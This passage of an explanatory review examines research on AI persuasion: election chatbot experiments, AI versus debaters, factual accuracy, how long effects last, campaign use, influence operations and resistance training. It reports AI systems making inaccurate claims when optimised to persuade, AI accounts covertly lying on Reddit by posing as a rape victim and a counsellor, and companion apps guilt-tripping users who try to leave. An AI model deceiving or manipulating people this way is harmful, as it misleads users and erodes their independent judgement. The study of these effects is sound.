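| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 pp |
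| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 pp |

These figures combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so one chatbot alone would have a smaller effect. In Canada, for example, support for Carney rose by 5.0 points during conversations with the chatbot that argued for him. The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump and Harris.

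Chatbots in the United States also made their own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote. In Canada, they had no reliable effect on turnout. After talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, Carney supporters who had been less than certain to vote became 5.4 points more likely to vote, but those who had been completely certain became 1.2 points less likely. This looks like regression to the mean.

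Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points during conversations in which the chatbot could use facts to argue for him, but by only 2.5 points when it was banned from using them. The ban did not reliably change voting intentions for Carney or either Polish candidate, so the evidence that facts win votes is less consistent than the Poilievre result alone suggests.

### An AI against debating champions

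These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but a skilled person might do just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Those people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

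The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
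| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The first four leads come from an analysis that pooled three experiments, while the last compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. In the same kind of comparison, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached.

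Coaching lasted about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed somebody's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the 1.0-point improvement could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately, and no human was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

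Among people who opposed a statement at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent in the human groups. These switches may involve only small changes in opinion. If support begins at the midpoint of the scale, moving from 45 to 55 counts as switching sides, but moving from 5 to 45 does not.

The experiments favoured the AI in some ways. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might have done better.

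### What happened when the AI slowed down

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one. The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the ordinary one.

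Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive than humans largely because it supplies more information. They compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 4 claims to 12 was associated with about the same increase in persuasion as going from 12 to 36. The 89 per cent applies only to differences between group averages, and it is much harder to predict how far any one person will move.

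Slowing the AI also shortened its messages and delayed its replies, and people found it less enjoyable and less understanding. The biggest drops, of nearly 12 points each, were in how strong people thought its arguments were and how much they felt they had learnt. This fits the explanation based on information, but because several things changed at once, it doesn't rule out the others.

Persuasion seems to depend on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. They therefore matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims. They may have chosen better claims or explained them better.

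### Why more claims might persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the effect of extra claims, and their data cannot separate them.

One possibility is that each claim an AI makes adds a little weight to its case. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If so, people who rebut some of the claims should be persuaded less, even if they cannot answer the rest.

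Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person. If each claim has the same independent chance p of being that point, then

chance that at least one of n claims works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim independently had a 5 per cent chance of moving a person, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one would succeed is 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. An AI could then move many different people without knowing anything about them, which would help explain why tailoring added so little. Rebutting most of the claims would not protect someone who was moved by one of the others.

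People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), with students who read either three or nine arguments for compulsory exams. Students who would not have to take the exams agreed more after reading nine arguments, even weak ones. Adding more weak arguments did not increase agreement among students who expected to take them. If AI persuasion works this way, people who care enough about the subject to judge the arguments themselves could resist it.

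Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some people three strong claims and others the same three plus twenty weak ones. *Just the Facts* found that reducing the number of claims does not always make an AI less persuasive.

### More claims, more mistakes

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the AI systems' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that an AI built for maximum persuasion would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

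David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 experiments and the election studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the research, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims make an AI more persuasive by telling one model to make information up. It did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from comparing all the conditions. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made the AI more persuasive.

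Even so, inaccurate claims did not seem to put the AI at much of a disadvantage. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's sense of having learnt a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

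This is understandable, because few people can tell just by reading whether a figure about public spending is right. But it means that people who judge an AI by how honest it seems will usually miss its mistakes.

The mistakes may also favour one side. In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though all had instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that this has an uncomfortable implication: persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what the models know.

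### From opinions to donations

In Hackenburg and colleagues' final contest between AI and human persuaders, people talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

People who talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The AI got more people to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts.

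This is a real choice about money, so it is better evidence than a rating, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to type, which may have favoured the AI.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to support various causes, for instance by signing real petitions with their name and email address. The AI's effect on people's opinions did not necessarily match its effect on their actions, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. For the Save the Children test, the researchers therefore told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

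### Ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments re-rated the same statements after a median gap of ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still statistically reliable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

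In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third remained after more than a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, almost none of it would be left after ten months. About a seventh was actually left by then, so the effect probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. This comparison is rough, though, because the experiments used different models and issues.

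The AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to argue back. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', because opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster. But the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size, which is some evidence against this explanation.

When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

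A shift of 1.9 points could still decide a close election if it applied to votes and reached enough people. But a campaign that wants the full effect would have to talk to voters shortly before they vote, or do so repeatedly. None of these experiments shows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### When conversation and tailoring did not help

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which asked people to explore their own reasons for changing their minds.

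Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. Debate and tailoring did no better than the general message, and the interview was often the least effective. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points.

The result on tailoring fits the 2025 British experiments, where the benefit was too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected. The result on conversation is harder to reconcile with them, because conversation added 3.6 points to GPT-4.5's effect. One likely reason for the difference is that Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept the arguments similar across their conditions. If conversation helps an AI mainly by giving it time to present more information, it should help less when the arguments are similar. Their conversations also lasted only a few minutes at most.

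This would mean that people don't become easier to persuade just because an AI talks with them. A long article with the same facts might work nearly as well if people read it to the end.

### When more evidence did not help

Telling a model to use evidence does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college tuition for illegal immigrants.

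In the first experiment, support for lower tuition was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group after a chatbot conversation and 13.5 points higher after a campaign video. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no clear difference between a chatbot and a video, so newer models may have become more persuasive than videos. The percentage-point figures are differences in the share of people who supported the policy, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

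In the second experiment, chatbots argued against people's existing views. The table shows how many more people took the chatbot's side than in the control group.

| Model | Overall effect | Effect on minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 16.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 14.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.7 pp |

The overall figures are uncertain because the effects varied with the issue and the side the chatbot took. The minimum wage figures are more precise and put the models in the same order. All of these models are at least a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is most persuasive today.

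Chen and colleagues told the models to provide facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments. It made no overall difference. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with it, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with it in the first experiment.

The researchers then had an AI rate how much each conversation relied on ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, while challenging the person's arguments had a negative one.

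These associations can mislead, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when someone already seems convinced, and it mainly has to challenge people who resist. Citing sources is also different from making many claims, since a model can list twenty facts without giving a source for any of them. Still, the findings suggest that adding statistics will not make every model more persuasive.

### When the advantage shrank with practice

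People may also get better at resisting an AI as they get used to it. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a ten-question quiz. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk each quiz taker into an answer, sometimes a right one and sometimes a wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses.

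Overall, people gave the answer that the AI wanted 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. The AI's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question, but shrank by about 1 point with each further question. By the tenth it would have been

13 − (9 × 1) = 4 points.

The human persuaders' success stayed about the same. Quiz takers may have learnt that the AI sometimes misled them, but the humans misled them too. Perhaps the AI's confident, polished style impressed them at first and then became familiar. The study lasted only about half an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI's lead would eventually disappear.

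Quiz takers resisted the AI more often than not when it argued for a wrong answer, but it still made them less accurate. They got 55 per cent of those questions right, while people who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. When the AI argued for the right answer, quiz takers got 82 per cent right.

### Which defences had a chance to work

These results most clearly suggest that AI can weaken one defence, counterarguing. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially disagreed with the statement. It was also somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more), which fits the idea that people need knowledge to find objections. But the researchers did not assign any participants to argue back, so they could not measure how much protection arguing back gave. If Tomaino and Jung are right that people argue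 less with a machine, some participants may hardly have argued back at all.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but they still moved towards its candidate. They might have moved further if they had not known, but the experiments had no uninformed group to compare them with.

In the contests between AI and human persuaders, people had little opportunity to reject the source, because they did not know whether they were talking to an AI and no party or company backed the message.

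People also had little chance to resist persuasion outside the conversation. Researchers paid them to take part, which largely kept them from avoiding the message, and asked for their opinion again as soon as the conversation ended. Most had no time to check a claim, sleep on it or ask a friend who shares their views. They heard only one side, whereas voters in an election can hear both. Ratings of agreement couldn't identify people who accepted an argument but decided it didn't matter.

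*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that participants in this kind of research often use the AI for the first time during the experiment. Outside the experiment, many people use the same assistant every day. They may learn which subjects it gets wrong and become more sceptical about those, or they may come to trust it because it is confident and agreeable, however often it is wrong.

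## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli asked why AI that beats champion debaters in experiments had had so little visible effect on public life. Any campaign or intelligence agency can use these models. If the models persuaded the public as well as they persuade paid participants, he argues, we should see the results by now. He looked at elections, foreign influence operations and social media, and found that AI was widely used, but saw no sign that it had changed many minds. His argument covers only messages that an AI writes to people, not, for example, an AI that decides what a social network shows its users.

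### Advertisements and polls

Supporters of candidates in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to estimates in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). This was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), so the 2024 total must have been about $60,000 at most.

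More than 90 per cent of the money spent on AI-made political advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told NHPR that the advertisements had not moved voters much, perhaps because many were absurd. One showed four left-wing politicians in bronze armour plotting inside a Trojan horse. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking that one advertisement was clearly fake, but couldn't remember what it was about. People may have had weaker defences against advertisements they didn't recognise as AI-made. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos didn't disclose that they used AI.

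These advertisements are a poor test of the persuasion researchers have measured. The Trojan horse advertisement is an ordinary attack ad that was cheap to make, and it cannot answer a viewer's objections or present 37 factual claims. The defeats don't show that the advertisements failed, because the same candidates might have lost by more without them.

Tadepalli relies more on the polls, which underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the polls would have missed some of the movement, and Republicans should have done better than predicted.

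This is decent evidence against a large late swing, but it can't rule out a small effect. If the advertisements won Republicans half a point, and the polls would otherwise have underestimated Democrats by four and a half, the error would still have been four points. Polls can be off by several points for many other reasons, such as who agrees to answer them. They also include anyone who changed their mind before the pollster called, so slow persuasion over several months would not appear as an error.

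### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns used AI in a way much closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had chatbots text voters. About 400 of the 23,000 texts his campaign sent, or 1.7 per cent, led to a conversation.

Marty Santalucia, whose firm runs such chatbots for Democrats, told CBS News that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. This is a vendor's general claim, although Tadepalli attributes it to a single campaign. If it held for Parsi, between 40 and 80 of his 23,000 voters had a long conversation. Even if the chatbot had changed the votes of one in 20 of all 400 people who replied, he would have gained 20 votes. The campaign is therefore evidence of how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot, but we can learn hardly anything from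 it about how persuasive the chatbot was.

Vendors' figures need careful interpretation. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that Santalucia said in July that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to the texts. He also said that two and a half million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1 per cent. Both could be true if most responses are a single word such as "STOP". He said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who engage exchange ten or more texts. These may be the same people who "stay for an hour", though they may not be texting continuously during that time.

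These numbers are evidence only that people used the chatbots, because none comes from comparing people who talked to a chatbot with similar people who did not. The chatbots may also help a campaign without persuading anyone. One vendor's system scores each voter's support from 0 to 100, and the campaign can use the scores to decide whom to contact again. Parsi phoned the voters the system ranked as strongly opposed to him.

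It may be too early to draw conclusions, because the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may stay hidden until 2027 or later, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning while relying heavily on digital advertising and voters' social media data. Campaigns have a reason to hide their use of AI. In 2024, three companies said that campaigns would buy their AI products only if the public never found out, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*. The same article reports that an Ohio congressional candidate's AI caller rang almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, and nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing that it was an AI volunteer.

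On the other hand, a company that could show that its chatbot wins votes would have good reason to advertise this, at least to other campaigns. The vendors' silence is therefore slightly stronger evidence than the candidates' silence that chatbots are not winning votes.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

It would be surprising if AI had transformed these elections, because hardly anything a campaign does changes many votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others, and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence about personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

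These experiments suggest that getting people's attention is not the only obstacle to persuasion by AI. Many of the voters had opened the door or picked up the phone, and they still voted as they would have anyway. By the last weeks of a general election, most people know which party they support and have heard the main arguments.

Later work found that advertisements have small but nonzero effects. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed political advertisements to survey participants in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved vote intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. The chatbots in the 2024 American election experiment had larger effects, with gaps of 2 to 3 points between people who talked to opposing chatbots. But both studies paid people to attend to a message and measured their intentions soon afterward.

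Kalla and Broockman also found an exception that AI might make more common. Working America, a labour canvassing group, ran field experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. Those voters remained persuadable until election day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, choosing whom to visit this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition. Such experiments are expensive with human canvassers, but a firm whose chatbots hold 35,000 conversations in a season could run one almost for free. Even a chatbot no more persuasive than a volunteer could therefore help its owner find the few voters who can be persuaded.

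### Influence operations and a covert test

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli cites the first report, which covered five operations. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one small community, to 6, for an operation that provokes a government response or violence. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

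The scale measures how far an operation spreads, and a message can spread without convincing anyone. Low scores still make mass persuasion unlikely, since people can't be persuaded by posts they never see. But that report is more than two years old, and a developer can only describe the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, and he may be right, but nobody has measured their effect. Whoever ran them might have been satisfied with making the position look popular.

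The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside the lab comes from an experiment that should not have been run, in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark to anyone who changes their view. Eagleman reports in *when the bots came to debate* that nobody noticed for four months. The comments earned this mark about 17 per cent of the time, or 18 per cent when the model had a rough profile of the poster.

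Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for persuasiveness. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated similar arguments. The accounts also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the test more realistic because of the lying, since people who want to use AI to do harm will not hold back from it.

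So an AI can persuade people who never agreed to take part, while other users post rival arguments in the same thread. But these people had asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do. Awarding the mark is also a public courtesy, so someone may give it for a good point and vote the same way as before. Linch still concludes that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, mainly because its visible effects on the world are so weak.

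### Why fraud is different

We can learn little about AI fraud from the lack of visible effects on elections. A political campaign needs to change thousands of minds, but a fraudster may need to persuade only one person. An AI that fails with 999 people in 1,000 would therefore be useless to a candidate but could still make a thief a lot of money.

A fraud against the engineering firm Arup used AI for manipulation rather than persuasion. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message asking for a secret transaction and suspected a trick. He then joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and afterwards transferred about $25 million. He was right to be suspicious, but he checked the request on a call that the thieves controlled.

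The loss shows that the deception worked, but not how much AI contributed. Thieves were impersonating managers by email long before deepfakes. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested AI's contribution more directly. They sent 101 people one of several kinds of phishing email, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link. Twelve per cent clicked on a generic email, 54 per cent on one by a human expert, and 54 per cent on one that an AI had researched and written by itself. The AI did no better than the expert, but it saves the time an expert has to spend on each victim. However, people who click on a link don't necessarily lose money.

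### What a paid conversation leaves out

Outside experiments, people also hear from the other side. If a chatbot persuades a voter that a tax cut will create jobs, a rival advertisement may tell her the next day that the cut will close her local hospital. If two equally persuasive chatbots reach the same voters, their effects could cancel out, and an observer would see no change in the result even though both had worked. Chatbots matter most when only one side has them or when one side's are much better.

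People also talk to each other. The voter's brother may think the tax cut is a terrible idea, and disagreeing with her family might cause friction that agreeing with a chatbot doesn't. She also has weeks to forget the figures or look them up.

Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer to discuss politics with an AI hold their views less firmly than others, which would make experiments overstate AI's power to persuade. Experiments could also understate it, because ethics committees require researchers to limit deception and usually to explain the study to participants afterwards, while covert persuaders do neither.

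### When nobody seems to be arguing

All the failures Tadepalli describes involve messages that people can recognise as attempts to influence them. People have less reason to be on guard when an assistant is answering a question they asked.

Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew survey in which 79 per cent of Americans under 30 said they at least occasionally see AI summaries when they search for information. The article also reports a test of what such summaries said about the 2025 election for governor of New Jersey. When asked what the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare, Google's AI cited nothing from his website. Its sources included a union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent, Mikie Sherrill. Sherrill's pages supplied about half of the citations in answers about her.

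The AI favoured Sherrill without being instructed to, because her official pages were easier for it to read than Ciattarelli's. The slant can also favour Republicans. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republican economic message than of the Democratic one, probably because Republicans repeat theirs more consistently. Both pieces show that one-sided answers reach people who think they are doing research, the situation Tomaino had in mind when he began by asking whether AI's biases could become our own. Neither piece shows that any voter changed their mind.

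A commercial aim may be even harder to notice. An article in Daily Maverick describes a hypothetical assistant that observes that its user has been sleeping badly, mentions a new drug that her insurance covers for $15, and offers to book an appointment for the next afternoon. Each statement could be true. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that most persuasion works like this, by showing people that something is in their interest. An AI could be extremely good at finding actions that benefit both its user and its owner. A user who checked the advice would find it sound and have no reason to resist, but she would not learn whether another treatment that didn't benefit the owner would have been better.

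People also grow fond of companion chatbots over long relationships. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies made people write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

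These apps tried to keep users' attention for a few more minutes, and nobody has shown that they can change users' politics. Trying to do so may not take much skill, because people who are confiding in something are unlikely to look for flaws in what it says. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who, after more than half an hour of texting with a campaign's chatbot, told it a story about her parents' racism that she said she had never shared with anyone, even though she knew it was a "digital assistant".

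### Repeated conversations

Very few researchers have followed people through repeated conversations. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to one of four language models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how strong their original arguments were and how much their views had changed, both on a scale from 1 to 100.

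Their conviction stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. People who reported more change tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also tended to enjoy effortful thinking, which fits the earlier evidence that strong arguments work best on people who think about them.

This is mildly reassuring, but less so than the title suggests. Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the study didn't measure any change during that conversation. In the early rounds, the researchers also offered them ready-made replies such as "What you wrote is incorrect because…", which encouraged them to argue back. The study had no control group. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

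Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, although lonely people may simply use it more. The researchers measured well-being, not opinions, so we can't tell from the study whether dependent users are easier to persuade. Four weeks is also short compared with the years many people will spend with the same assistant.

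### How to detect a small effect on many people

An influence that changes one vote in a thousand would be invisible to everyone it touched, and could still decide a close election. Finding it takes very large groups. If voters are about evenly split, a researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect needs roughly

people in each group = 4 ÷ (effect)²,

with the effect written as a proportion, so that 1 percentage point is 0.01.

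| True effect on votes | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 pp | 1,600 |
| 1 pp | 40,000 |
| 0.1 pp | 4 million |

Suppose a campaign texts a random half of its voters, 1.7 per cent of them talk to the chatbot, and it changes the votes of 5 per cent of those who do. The average effect on everyone texted is 0.017 × 5 = 0.085 percentage points. To detect it, the campaign would need about five and a half million people in each group, which is impossible in a single congressional district.

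It would be much cheaper for the campaign to wait until people reply and only then assign them at random, half to a chatbot that argues for the candidate and half to one that discusses something irrelevant, such as recycling. The campaign would then need about 3,200 people who reply and later say how they voted. At Parsi's response rate, that would take some 190,000 texts, and more if many people ignored the later survey. Santalucia's firm has sent over three million, so the companies that run these chatbots could already have settled much of the argument.

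Turnout is easier to study than vote choice because American states record who voted but not for whom. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) used these records to measure how an eight-month, $8.9 million digital advertising campaign against Trump affected turnout among two million voters in 2020. They found almost no effect on average. But turnout appeared to rise by about 0.4 percentage points among likely Biden supporters and fall by about 0.3 among likely Trump supporters, changes that a smaller study would have missed.

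The persuasive effect of a popular AI assistant is hard to measure because almost nobody is left to compare its users with. Economists faced a similar problem with television. But Fox News reached American towns at different times, depending on their cable companies, so Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) could compare over 9,000 towns with and without it. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000.

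Assistants usually reach a whole country on the same day, so there is rarely a natural comparison group. A developer could create one by giving a random group of users the old version of a model for a few months, then surveying both groups about subjects on which the two versions differ. Outsiders could pay volunteers to switch to a randomly chosen assistant. Outsiders can also put the same political questions to an assistant thousands of times and count what it cites and leaves out, which would reveal a slant in the answers before anyone knew whether it had changed a vote.

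## Can warnings and training strengthen resistance?

Influence that researchers struggle to measure is also hard for those affected to notice. They might resist it better if someone prepared them for it or pointed it out as it happened. Psychologists have tried to prepare people since the early 1960s, and two 2026 experiments tested newer methods against AI chatbots.

### Vaccinating a belief

The American psychologist William McGuire compared a belief that nobody attacks to a person raised in a germ-free room, who looks healthy but has no immunity. His remedy, inoculation, has three parts. A warning that others dispute their belief gives people a reason to defend it. They then face a weakened attack, usually a brief mention of one or two objections. Finally, they practise refuting the objections or read a refutation.

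McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students, using health beliefs that almost everyone accepts, such as that everybody should see a doctor at least once a year. An inoculating text mentioned the objections that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation, then refuted both. A supportive text only gave reasons for the belief, such as that check-ups catch illnesses early. Students then read a full attack built on two objections, either the ones they had seen refuted or new ones.

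The table shows how firmly they held the beliefs afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 15.

| Read before the attack | No attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive text | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive text, then refutation | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |

The supportive text produced the strongest beliefs until somebody attacked them. McGuire thought students paid it little attention because it seemed to state the obvious. The refutation gave almost complete protection against the objections it covered but none against new ones, although McGuire's other experiments had found some protection against these too. Students who read both texts resisted new objections better, perhaps because the refutation had made them want the reasons in the supportive text.

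McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis reported their first inoculation experiment in too little detail for anyone to calculate the size of the effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated it with 679 students at Dutch universities, who read an attack on their beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Inoculated students kept their beliefs better than those who had read supportive texts or nothing. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't already hold the beliefs firmly, so the result is weak evidence about disputed subjects such as immigration.

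John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the later research in a 2010 meta-analysis. Compared with no treatment, inoculation increased resistance by about 0.43 standard deviations, so the average inoculated person resisted better than about two thirds of untreated people. Inoculation worked as well against new objections as against those the treatment had refuted, which is more hopeful than the results in McGuire's table. But the protection weakened after about two weeks, and people who felt more threatened by the coming attack did not reliably resist it better. The warning may therefore contribute less to resistance than McGuire supposed.

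### Learning the tricks

A refutation written in advance covers only the arguments its author foresaw, and an AI can produce others. Many researchers now inoculate people against manipulation techniques instead. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, the player runs a fake news site and gains followers by impersonating experts, stirring up anger and spreading conspiracy theories. Someone who has used a trick should find it easier to recognise, whatever the subject.

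Players do rate fake headlines as less reliable after the game. The difficulty is that they would also do so if the game had made them distrust headlines in general. Researchers can separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method that distinguishes how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. The usual measure of the first is

discrimination = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of true items called fake),

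where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The invented figures below compare two players who started out the same.

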